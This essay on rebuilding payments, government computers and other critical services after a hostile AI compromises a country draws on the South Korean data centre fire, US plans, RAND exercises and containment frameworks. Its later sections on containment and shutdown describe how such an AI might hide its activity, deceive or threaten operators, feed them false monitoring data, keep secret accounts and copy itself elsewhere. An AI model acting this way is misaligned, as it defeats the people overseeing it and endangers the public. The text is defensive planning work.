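Finnish shops can also take some payments offline, but who bears the loss depends on how the customer pays. Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), from the financial industry's trade association, says that the card issuer bears the risk when a customer uses a PIN and the chip permits the purchase. If the shop accepts a contactless or phone payment and the bank later refuses it, the shop loses the money. Up to 78% of Finnish terminal payments are contactless, so a shop will turn many customers away unless it takes on the risk of accepting them. Finance Finland estimates that offline payments could continue for about a week.

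These systems assume that shops have electricity, and Finance Finland's assessment also assumes a working cash register. After a general compromise, the terminals would also be suspect. A compromised terminal might display SEK 200 and charge SEK 2,000, but the limits on the chip would restrict how much each customer could lose. Those limits also make the method temporary, because banks can't raise them while the cards are offline, and a card that has reached its limit can't be used until it reconnects. Reconnecting every card after a week would mean trusting the banks' computers long before auditors could check them.

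### Cash needs computers too

Cash is a fallback because two people can exchange banknotes without a computer. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) recommends that households keep about SEK 1,000 per adult at home in mixed denominations, intended to cover a week's essential purchases. The Riksbank also encourages people to use cash regularly so that the systems for handling it keep running.

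Getting more cash is harder because a cash machine normally needs electricity and a data link to check with the bank's computer that the customer has enough money. Banks and cash-transport firms also use computers to track notes and plan deliveries. If those computers fail, notes pile up in supermarket safes while households run out. Shops could put some of the money back into circulation by paying staff and local suppliers in cash.

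A bank failure can make the shortage worse. Välimäki expects that if a cyberattack closed one Finnish bank, at least some customers of the other banks would rush to withdraw cash. A central bank can respond to an ordinary run by supplying more money, but more money doesn't help much if the banks can't tell who is entitled to it. An early limit on withdrawals would slow the run, and a government can announce one over the radio.

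### How early should finance come?

Card payments need electricity and telecommunications, so trusted computers would be of little use to banks until those services can support them. Finance Finland (2023) argued that planners should consider the resilience of society as a whole, because a long failure of power or communications would harm far more than finance. The US rules for repairing circuits put banking in their lowest category of essential services, behind hospitals and utilities.

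Rationing can also replace payments for a while. Officials with a list of residents can hand out fixed amounts of food and fuel without knowing anyone's bank balance. A power company can feed and house its repair crews and promise to pay them later. Blood testing and urgent scanning have no substitute this simple, so they have a stronger claim to the first trusted machines than payment systems do.

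But rationing works best for goods that the government already holds. Bread depends on a farmer, a mill, a bakery and several lorry drivers, all of whom have to buy things from other people. The Finnish Government points out in its bill that emergency supply arrangements also fail if the authorities can't pay. A supplier that has worked with a utility for years might deliver transformer parts on a signed promise to pay, but a foreign supplier that has seen the country's banks fail probably would not.

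How long finance can wait therefore depends largely on how long people will work and deliver goods on credit. Nobody has measured this for a whole country under attack, but a week seems a sensible target for restoring a basic payment method, because household cash and offline cards may run out by about then. Banks should protect their records much sooner. On the first day they can disconnect their vaults and store the latest copies, which takes few trusted staff and no immediate audit. Their full systems can wait until hospitals' essential machines are restored, and share and bond trading can wait longer still.

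### A minimal core for finance

The core needs a dated list of balances and a slow payment method with a low cap. For a country with five million account holders, a list with 100 bytes for each person's name, account number and balance would take up 500 megabytes and fit on one CD. Banks could also print the list. If they split it among 500 branches, each would have 10,000 names, or about 170 pages at 60 lines a page.

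Investigators would choose the date of the backup list. An older list is safer but less current, and a low withdrawal cap makes the choice easier. Finance Finland puts one person's essential spending at about €100 a week, based on a budget for a single woman in the Helsinki region. If everyone can withdraw only that much, it hardly matters at first whether an account holds €3,000 or €30,000. The state could advance money to people with too little in their accounts, and clerks would record the advances on the same list.

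Each person would collect cash or a numbered paper voucher from one assigned branch, where a clerk would check their identity and mark the list to prevent a second claim. If five million people each drew €100 a week, payments would total €500 million a week. If 5% of that went to the wrong people, the weekly loss would be €25 million. A government could agree in advance to cover this loss so that banks and shops would take part.

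A €100 limit would be too low for a fuel distributor or a company repairing the grid. These firms would need a separate list with higher limits, and two officials could sign each payment after phoning the recipient on a known number. Once a week, the banks would exchange their vouchers and payment slips and add up what they owed one another.

Most of this could run on paper, but a few offline computers would make it faster. Twenty regional offices with two machines each would need 40. If each machine took eight hours to check, as assumed for Irish hospitals, 15 auditors could check them all in under three days. House purchases, loan repayments and share sales would stay frozen until banks had compared lists from several dates and investigated any large unexplained changes.

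## Government services: South Korea's ranked list after the 2025 data centre fire

A government that hands out rations or emergency cash needs a reliable list of residents, which it usually keeps on a computer. South Korea's public bodies run about 15,000 computer systems. On 26 September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon knocked out 709 of them overnight. Officials had already graded these systems by importance, so the recovery shows how much a ranked list helps when hundreds of systems fail together.

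### The fire and the first restarts

The centre belongs to the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs computers for ministries and local governments. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement because officials thought they were a fire risk. At about 20:15 one of the batteries caught fire. According to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan for redesigning the government's systems, staff cut the power to the burning room at 23:02 and shut down the rest of the centre between 02:50 and 06:20.

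By the government's first count, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 as a precaution. In the rush they skipped the normal shutdown sequence, which strained some components, and crews had to replace parts when they restarted the machines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*. Cutting the power to contain a hostile AI could do similar damage, and replacements would have to come from a limited stock of trusted parts.

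The servers needed cooling and a network before crews could restore any service, even the most important one. Crews had the air conditioning on the second to fourth floors working by 05:30 on 28 September, and the network and security equipment by 11:25. They began restoring the systems at 20:00 that day, two days after the fire started.

### How officials ranked the systems

South Korean government agencies graded their own computer systems from 1 (highest) to 4, using criteria from the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. The ministry's draft decree, *전자정부법 시행령 일부개정령안*, lists the main criteria as the importance of the service, the number of users, and the number of other systems that a failure would affect. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) quotes Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security, as saying that a Grade 1 system scores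 over 90 points. The grades applied to individual systems, whereas US lists of critical functions name broad services such as supplying water.

On 27 September the vice interior minister promised to restore the services with the greatest public impact first. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Priority Recovery for Government24 and Post Office Financial Services*, these included Government24, the main website for public services, and the post office's banking and mail. That evening the minister, Yun Ho-jung, gave the disaster headquarters (CDSCH) a more detailed recovery sequence, according to the newspaper's *CDSCH*. Crews would restart the undamaged systems by grade, beginning with those that affected public safety, property and the economy, and rebuild the 96 destroyed systems at a different government centre, in Daegu.

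The layout of the building soon interfered with these priorities. The ministry had prioritised both the post office's banking and mail services, and the Chuseok holiday was about to increase demand for deliveries. However, banking was likely to return first because its servers were on the second floor, while the mail servers were reportedly on the fifth, where the fire had been.

Some ministries also worked around systems that were still down. Officials normally log in through a government-wide certificate system, which was slow to come back. The finance ministry switched to its own passwords and one-time codes so it could make its month-end payments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Differences in Government IT System Recovery Speed*. Irish hospitals, by contrast, had to wait for their login directory to be restored.

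### The lost inventory

South Korea's data centre had a complete list of its applications, but the fire disabled the computer that stored it. Ireland's health service had no complete list when attackers struck.

The government worked from a list of 647 systems for almost two weeks, then raised the total to 709 on 9 October. By then, crews had restored N-TOPS, the internal management system NIRS used to track its other systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

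The first list also had many of the grades wrong:

| | List of 30 September | List of 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 38 | 40 |
| Grade 2 | 86 | 68 |
| Grade 3 | 294 | 261 |
| Grade 4 | 229 | 340 |
| Total | 647 | 709 |

The top three grades shrank by 49 systems in total, even though Grade 1 grew by two. At least 49 entries on the first list were therefore graded too high or did not belong there. Crews may have spent some of the first fortnight on systems that were less important than they thought.

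N-TOPS would probably score poorly for number of users, since only data centre staff need it. But it should have been among the first systems restored, because without it nobody could be sure what else was missing.

A printed copy would have solved this problem cheaply. At 60 lines a page, a list of 709 systems fills 12 pages, and all 15,000 would fit in about 250. Each entry should also give the system's location and the other systems it needs, which would make the list several times longer but still manageable. Paper is also safer against a hostile AI, which could edit a digital list to move a system it wanted to use to the top.

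### The order in which systems returned

The Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire* gives the government's count for 11 October, and the same newspaper's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%* gives the count for 24 October. The figures by grade for 14 November are calculated from published percentages.

| Date | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Total |
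|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 30 | 32 | 101 | 75 | 238 |
| 24 October | 34 | 52 | 183 | 212 | 481 |
| 31 October | 40 | 63 | 232 | 296 | 631 |
| 14 November | 40 | 67 | 257 | 332 | 696 |
| 30 December | 40 | 68 | 261 | 340 | 709 |

The grades seem to have made a difference at first. By the evening of 29 September, 20 of the 36 Grade 1 systems then listed were running, compared with only about a tenth of all systems. Progress on Grade 1 then almost stopped, with only 22 running by 7 October, when crews restored two census websites and a regulator's internal mail, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire': 25.2% of Paralyzed Administrative Systems Restored*. On 24 October, 395 systems in the two lower grades were running, while 22 in the top two were not.

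Fire damage explains much of this. The fifth floor held 330 of the 647 systems on the first list. One room there burned out, and two others filled with dust that crews had to remove before they could restart the equipment. One of the dusty rooms got its power back on 11 October. In the other, crews finished cleaning eight storage units only on 17 October, three weeks after the fire. A Grade 1 system in that room had to wait while Grade 4 systems on lower floors restarted.

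Dependencies also delayed systems whose own servers were undamaged. Many of them were connected to machines on the fifth floor, so crews had to find other ways to get them working.

The government expected replacements for the destroyed servers to start arriving around 15 October. On 21 October, the cabinet approved 152 billion won (roughly $110 million) for the recovery, most of it for computing equipment. The number of systems running doubled between 11 and 24 October, but only four more Grade 1 systems were running by the end of that period.

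About 700 people were working on the recovery by the end of September, most of them maintenance staff. They could not all work on the same system, because NIRS ran the machines while each ministry ran its own software. A contractor who looked after a census website probably couldn't have rebuilt the post office's mail system. If the mail system was waiting for a new server, it made sense for the contractor to finish the website.

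Work on the 395 lower-grade systems would be a sign of bad triage if it had used servers, cleaning crews or specialists that the other 22 needed, but the published counts don't show whether it did. A ranked list is most useful for deciding which of two systems gets something they both need. To schedule the rest of the work, officials also need to know how long each repair will take and what has to happen before it.

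The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection (BAI), was more critical. NIRS's 2025 manual set no target recovery times for the different levels, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The auditors found that NIRS had delayed recovery by concentrating first on the worst-damaged rooms without considering priorities. Of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four. The auditors must have used a different list from the ministry's, which had only 40 systems in Grade 1.

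The audit is hard to reconcile with Yun's instructions and the quick return of the first 20 Grade 1 systems. Perhaps crews on the lower floors followed the grades while those on the fifth floor worked room by room. If so, the ranking failed on the fifth floor, where it mattered most because spare servers and specialists were scarcest.

Public safety was supposed to come first, but the last two Grade 1 systems to return were for disasters. A public service for emergency information came back on 30 October, and a portal for managing disasters followed a day later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Recovery Rate Nears 90%*. A storm or earthquake in the five weeks they were down could have made the delay very harmful.

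The counts also include some systems that only partly worked. On 24 October officials counted Munseo24, which the public and government offices use to exchange documents, as restored, although users still couldn't send files larger than 20 megabytes or get the usual notices about their documents. Irish teams similarly reported applications as "green" before they worked, but the features missing from Munseo24 were minor. For triage, it would help to count a system as restored once its essential part works, and to list the missing features separately.

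### Disease surveillance without its platform

The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency lost the platform through which hospitals and laboratories report infectious diseases, and did not get it back until 28 October. In the meantime, it collected reports in three ways, depending on how urgent the disease was:

- For the most dangerous diseases, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers, doctors telephoned the agency's 1339 hotline, which normally answers questions from the public.
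- For diseases that doctors must report within 24 hours, such as measles, they phoned or faxed their local health centre. Staff there entered the details in an online form from Naver, a Korean internet company. The agency had this working within a day.
- For diseases such as influenza, which the agency tracks through a sample of clinics, the clinics filled in a standard spreadsheet each week and uploaded it through Google Forms.

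The online form collected only essentials, such as the disease, the patient's age range, the date and the number of cases. It left out names and dates of birth. Regional staff phoned to check reports when necessary.

After the platform returned, health centres loaded the official reports into it, and the agency compared its figures with those from the temporary forms for a group of common diseases. The forms had recorded 3,913 cases, about 95% of the platform's 4,098. Among the more common diseases, the forms did worst on pertussis (whooping cough) and hepatitis C, recording 350 hepatitis C cases against the platform's 401. Some cases were probably missing from the forms because laboratories confirmed them later.

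The agency also calculated a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals, but even a fairly careless count would have produced a high correlation, because chickenpox had more than 1,600 cases in both sets and cholera had one. The totals also can't show whether reports arrived quickly enough to stop an outbreak.

After a general compromise, Naver and Google would be as suspect as the government's own computers. The agency thought it had too many reports to collect by phone or fax, but it might be able to collect daily totals that way. The diseases it compared averaged about 130 cases a day across roughly 261 health centres. If each centre made one five-minute call a day to read out its totals, the calls would take about 22 hours, or a day's work for three clerks. The number of calls would stay the same in a large epidemic, though each would take longer.

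The agency kept disease reporting going for a month while the usual reporting system was down. Planners who rank only systems would miss this possibility and might give disease reporting a trusted server that a hospital laboratory needed more.

### Audits and new grades

Crews finished work in Daejeon on 14 November. On 30 December, 95 days after the fire, the government announced that all 709 systems were back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. But restoring a system did not always bring back its data. The fire destroyed G-Drive, a shared store for officials' working documents that had no outside backup. About 191,000 officials lost the files they had saved there.

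The auditors put the total damage at 351 billion won, compared with NIRS's estimate of about 60 billion. They found that unlicensed subcontractors had dismantled the batteries without fully cutting the power. Five months before the fire, NIRS had turned away fire safety inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

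Few systems had a second site ready to take over. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems on the first list had a backup server elsewhere, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. One agency asked for such a backup for a Grade 1 system in March 2024. NIRS replied a month later that it could not build one until it had settled its policy.

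In 2026 the interior ministry regraded all 15,033 public systems, after finding that some with a large effect on daily life had recovered late because they had few users and therefore low grades. The new grades depend mainly on how an outage would affect the public (Lee 2026, *Public Information Systems Reclassified*). A committee reviewed the grades that agencies requested, raising some and lowering others. This check is useful because any agency has a reason to exaggerate its own importance.

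The table combines the final number of systems in each grade with the recovery targets that the National AI Strategy Committee proposed in February.

| Grade | Systems | Proposed recovery time | Proposed backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, national core | 73 | Within an hour | Two sites running at once with the same data |
| A2, essential to the public | 157 | 3 to 12 hours | A standby system at a second site |
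| A3, important administration | 671 | 1 to 5 days | A continuously updated copy of the data, to load onto other servers |
| A4, general | 14,132 | None given | Backup copies stored at another site |

The top grade has only 73 systems, which makes it short enough to use in a crisis. Public safety has 22 of them, including the police emergency line and wildfire monitoring. Customs has 15 and health and welfare only 11, which may be right for a country that depends on trade, but customs officers could probably clear urgent cargo on paper for a while. The committee proposed taking such substitutes into account, which is close to the rule Irish health staff worked out during their own recovery.

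The grades also determine who gets expensive backups. For 2026 the government planned 13 pairs of sites in which both sites run at once, for 212 billion won, and 121 of the simpler data copies, for 94 billion. Each pair would cost about 16 billion won on average, and each copy less than 0.8 billion. The government also plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and to require agencies with backup sites to hold a realistic drill at least once a year. One model for these drills is a test by Korea's nuclear power company, which cut the power to its own headquarters without warning.

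### If the machines had been compromised

Once a surviving server in Daejeon had power, cooling and any new parts it needed, crews had to test whether it worked, but not whether an adversary controlled it. They could also move systems to Daegu without worrying about infecting the computers there.

After a compromise, each of those restarts would need an audit. With 15 auditors and eight hours per system, the same figures as for the Irish hospitals, checking the 108 systems in Grades 1 and 2 would take about a week and a half. The 395 lower-grade systems that were running on 24 October would take more than five weeks. Eight hours is optimistic, since one government system may use many servers.

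After the fire, crews could restore a census website without delaying the post office because different people worked on each. If auditors were scarce, the same ones would have to check every system, so time they spent on the website would delay more important work. Restoration would therefore have to follow a ranked list much more strictly than it did in Daejeon.

Staff fatigue would also be a bigger problem for a country with 15 trusted auditors, because it couldn't quickly find another 15. NIRS could bring in more contractors, but by 9 October Yun was promising extra people to relieve exhausted crews, and a ministry employee had died while working on the response.

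The new backups would protect less well against a hostile AI that altered records than against a fire. A false entry in the register of residents would pass into the backup, as false balances would pass into a bank's vault. Running two sites at once, the most expensive protection on the list, would offer little defence because the second site would copy the false entry almost immediately. An older copy in storage, the method proposed for the least important systems, would be more useful.

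South Korea has a backup centre in a tunnel at Gongju, protected against earthquakes and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. But it receives much of its data over a network, which an AI might also be able to use. In 2025 NIRS made offline copies only once a month, so the latest were probably almost four weeks old when the fire broke out. Keeping a year of these monthly copies for each of the 73 A1 systems would require 876 sets of data, but auditors could compare them to find when an intruder began to change the records.

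## What existing national and AI emergency plans put first

South Korea's grades cover only the computers that public bodies run. After a general compromise, officials would also have to weigh those computers against the ones in power stations, telephone exchanges, private hospitals and banks. Several US plans cover all these sectors. Since 2025, researchers and government agencies have also published plans for what to do if an AI escapes human control.

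### The US list of 55 functions

In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines them as functions of government and business so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would debilitate the country's security, economy, or public health and safety. Corruption belongs in the definition because a function can fail while its computers keep running, as when a bank shows its customers false balances.

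Nine of the functions connect people and machines, for example through radio broadcasting and satellite links. Another nine involve distribution, such as delivering electricity. Of the rest, 24 manage activities such as elections and 13 supply essentials such as water.

CISA did not rank the functions in this list. The nine in the first group are in alphabetical order, from "Operate Core Network" to wireline telephone service. CISA planned to sort the functions into tiers in a risk register, but only to decide which risks to reduce before an emergency. Such a ranking could be misleading in a recovery. For example, a stock exchange with poor security may need a lot of protection beforehand but still be able to stay closed for weeks afterwards.

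CISA officials told GAO that they meant the list of 55 functions to help them assess how failures spread between sectors. Planners could use it to start a map of dependencies for recovery. There are 2,970 possible dependencies of one function on another. At ten minutes each, experts would need about 500 hours to assess them all, so three people could finish in a month and print the result.

South Korea's 2026 regrading produced a ranking, but it can't help an official decide whether to restore a tax office or a private bank first. The United States has a list that includes both but doesn't rank one above the other.

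### A plan for the economy

In January 2021 Congress ordered the President to prepare a plan to maintain and restore the US economy after a severe cyberattack or other disaster. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers, officials and outside experts, had recommended this in 2020. Section 9603 of the annual defence act required the plan to identify which parts of the economy should have priority, and listed candidates such as bulk power, wholesale payments, communications networks, pipelines and shipping. The plan also had to identify which sectors would need protected, uncorrupted copies of their data to recover quickly.

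The Biden administration said in 2023 that existing emergency arrangements were broadly adequate and did not write a separate plan. People who had worked on the commission objected that this wasn't what Congress had asked for.

The administration's position is reasonable for most disasters, because a hurricane or an attack on one pipeline company affects one region or industry, and the responding agencies can get help from elsewhere. In a general compromise, however, every agency would want the same auditors and clean machines at once, and each agency's own plan would favour its own sector. A plan like the one Congress described could have settled some of those claims in advance. The request for uncorrupted data is also well suited to a hostile AI, because Sheltered Harbor's vaults protect customers' accounts but not a pipeline company's control settings.

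### The "black" level

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, sets out how US agencies would work together during a major cyberattack. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews, November 2026) still described the update as a draft.

The draft includes a severity scale from zero (white), for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to five (black), for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. A general compromise would be at level five from the first day. The scale would show that the emergency was extreme, but officials couldn't use it to choose between a hospital and a power company that were both at level five.

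Under the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group coordinates federal operations. The FBI leads the effort to investigate and counter the threat, intelligence officials analyse it, and CISA gives technical help to affected organisations. CISA would therefore receive many of the requests for scarce experts. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was still recovering from major cuts to its workforce. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. An accurate count of available experts would help greatly with triage, but officials would still need a rule for assigning them.

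Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations should plan for no service as well as poor service. For many functions, this planning would probably save more trusted equipment than a better severity scale would, since a hospital that can work on paper for a week doesn't need a clean server on the first day.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher separates cases in which people could regain control of an AI at extreme cost from cases in which they could not regain it. A response plan is useful only in the first kind. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, from adversarial ones, in which a hostile AI deliberately resists control.

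Each type has three classes of containment:

| Class | Against an AI that resists control | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use another AI against it | Use automatic off switches and require human approval at set points |
| 1 | Divide or shut down networks, deny it computing power, coordinate with other countries | Order emergency shutdowns across a sector, divide national networks |
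| 2 | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm | Shut systems down in several countries at once |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against an AI that resists, people should authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A Class 0 response affects at most about one data centre. A Class 2 response could harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so it is only for preventing something even worse.

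Responders aim these measures at five things an advanced AI needs: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly from least to most harmful to shut down. Reversing the list gives a crude order for restoration, with electricity first and data centres last.

Even the least harmful shutdown may be becoming more harmful. In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, transport and communications, while AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to replace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. If a utility relies on a model in a remote data centre to do its planning, closing that data centre could disrupt the local power supply. The utility's engineers would need to know how to plan without the model before the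 data centre closed.

Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class is that the damage from the incident should be of about the same order as the damage from containment. This is hard to apply because the damage from containment depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks costs $10 billion a day. Three days would cost $30 billion, but 90 days would cost $900 billion. If an AI had already done $100 billion of damage, the rule would justify the shorter shutdown and not the longer one, and nobody would know at the start how long removing the AI would take. Past damage may also be a poor guide to what a hostile AI would do if left alone. Officials would have to estimate both the length of the shutdown and the future damage, and they could easily underestimate both.

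### Recovery while the AI is still there

Gruetzemacher wants responders to neutralize the threat before they lift containment, but considers containment alone enough for recovery to begin. Recovery would be much easier and less painful, though, if responders had already removed the AI.

One way to do this is to restore power while keeping networks and people's own devices disconnected. If responders cut the power to contain the AI, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. A town would then have lights, refrigeration and working water pumps, but no internet. Ukraine's electricity companies did something similar on a small scale after the 2015 attack, supplying customers for more than two months while operating substations by hand.

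The main difficulty is knowing when to restore the networks. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably not reveal itself, and that people would be very tempted to reconnect. Weeks without any sign of the AI would be weak evidence that it was gone, since a dormant copy would show no signs either. Replacing the networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. Replacement would also take far more trusted hardware than a country is likely to have.

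Another proposal, which Gruetzemacher takes from Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, is to build an AI that finds and destroys the hostile one. It would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Auditors would have to decide whether to trust it before releasing it, and if they trusted it wrongly, there would be two hostile AIs. Gruetzemacher also recommends restarting machines in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. This is a more modest measure, but on a compromised machine the auditors would have to check the safe mode itself.

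### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

In 2025 RAND ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, using a crisis much like this one (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played a committee of senior national security officials advising the President. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, but the mix varied a lot between groups. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

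The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

Participants spent much of the first turn trying to work out who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a possible war if it was China and to get China's help to stop the attacker if it was an AI, and they did not think they could do both. Who attacked matters much less for the order of restoration. Participants identified some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications.

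All four groups wanted to shut down dangerous equipment selectively, but they did not know which equipment was most at risk or how to switch it off. They started from the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors because they had nothing better. The list shows which industries matter, but protecting a city's water supply also requires knowing which pumps to unplug and whether staff can run them by hand.

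They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, because they thought an AI might have compromised the existing ones too badly to recover easily. Only one group pointed out that the telephone network might not be trustworthy either, and asked for secure communications equipment that was ready to use out of the box. The groups planned to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, so they would need a trusted link before they could do almost anything else they recommended.

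Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. For example, people living near a hospital could break its only clean CT scanner if they had heard that computers were dangerous. Public instructions should therefore name the kinds of device to switch off, and tell people to unplug them instead of breaking them.

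Smith and colleagues ran discussions, so they learned what participants wanted but did not test whether it would work. The exercise also ended while the attack was still under way, before participants had to give clean equipment to one sector and refuse it to another. Adding a third turn, set a month later with 100 clean computers and requests for 1,000, would be an easy way to find out how officials make that choice.

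### Guidance for AI developers

Official guidance mostly deals with an earlier stage, before an AI has spread through a country. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They mainly recommend ways to detect the problem, raise the alarm and contain the AI. These could prevent a general compromise but wouldn't help much in deciding what to restore after one.

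In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise companies to limit what their agents can reach, prepare ways to stop them quickly, run drills, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

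The recovery stage, which here means safely switching the AI back on, has one practice: verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume its work. A company can reasonably attempt this check because it owns the machines on which it was testing the agent. A government doing the same for a whole country would have to check equipment belonging to millions of people, many of whom would want to get back online quickly.

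Still, the principle of checking the barrier before resuming normal work would also apply to a hospital or a power company. The agencies also mention clean recovery baselines, which are known good versions of a system to return to, as part of ordinary preparation. An AI company that kept such copies offline, along with records of what its agent could reach, could save auditors a lot of searching.

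### Governance first or power first?

Gruetzemacher argues that recovery could concentrate on governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains if society had already made itself resilient enough. The recommended preparations include food supplies, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity, so leaving electricity, food and medicine off the list of recovery priorities does not necessarily conflict with restarting the grid first.

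The list therefore suits a country that can already provide food, medical care and electricity during a shutdown. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments are this well prepared, and says that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. An unprepared country has to put electricity and basic medical care ahead of banks and most digital infrastructure.

A small part of governance has to be restored very early, because someone has to decide which hospital gets the first clean analyser, and the people who lose the argument have to accept the decision. This takes a few leaders who can meet or talk by radio, a way to prove that their orders are genuine, and a written record. Restoring this part early would barely delay the grid, because it needs very little trusted equipment. Similarly, under US rules for repairing circuits, telephone companies restore the lines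 they need for their own repairs before the President's. Tax offices, ministry email and most public websites can wait.

Another reason Gruetzemacher cares about governance is that a fast recovery would still be inadequate if it concentrated power in too few hands. Whoever controls a short supply of electricity, food and money after a general compromise will have enormous influence. A legislature could limit this by meeting in person every few weeks to review the order of restoration, using paper records.

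### Restore quickly or stay disconnected?

Plans for ordinary emergencies aim to restore normal service quickly. In Gruetzemacher's framework, responders restore normal service only after they have removed the AI, even though each extra day of containment causes more harm.

The conflict is less severe for functions that can work alone. Crews can operate a generator, a blood analyser or a CT scanner without a data link, so they can restore these while the networks are still off. Payments between distant banks and the systems that track national food deliveries are much harder to run offline. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains.

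Three of Gruetzemacher's four priorities (digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains) depend heavily on networks. During containment they can return only in reduced forms, such as vouchers, printed orders and lorry drivers with paper lists. Their full versions have to wait until after neutralization. Planners could write two lists, one for when networks are off and one for when it is safe to reconnect. A single list would fix the order of a national payment network and a town's blood laboratory for both periods, although the laboratory should come first during containment and may need nothing more afterwards.

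Some countries could not keep food moving for long using paper records. They might have to build a small, separate network from trusted equipment, just for food and fuel orders, before they had removed the AI. This would be risky, but waiting could lead to hunger. The network should have no connection to the old one and should carry short messages in a fixed format, which auditors can check much more easily than email or web pages.

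Using AI for defence creates a similar conflict. In every RAND exercise, at least some participants thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI attacks and wanted to keep developing it during the crisis. Class 1 containment might close the data centres that this defensive AI runs on. A government could exempt one isolated data centre, but auditors would have to check it very early, and it would use clean chips and experts that a hospital also needed. This would be a poor use of those chips and experts unless the defensive AI could substantially speed up neutralization.

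### Who would have the authority?

Cutting off a single dangerous AI already involves many people. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps, from the most precise to the least:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
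| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

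An AI could cause several of these failures deliberately, by deceiving or threatening the people in charge or by supplying them with false monitoring data. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more buildings to consider than the data centres where companies train models.

If the companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to cut the AI's power is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that this may be too slow, because the AI could copy itself elsewhere before the disconnection takes effect. Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned with a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law therefore matters most before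 such an emergency, when a lawful order to cut the power could still prevent a general compromise.

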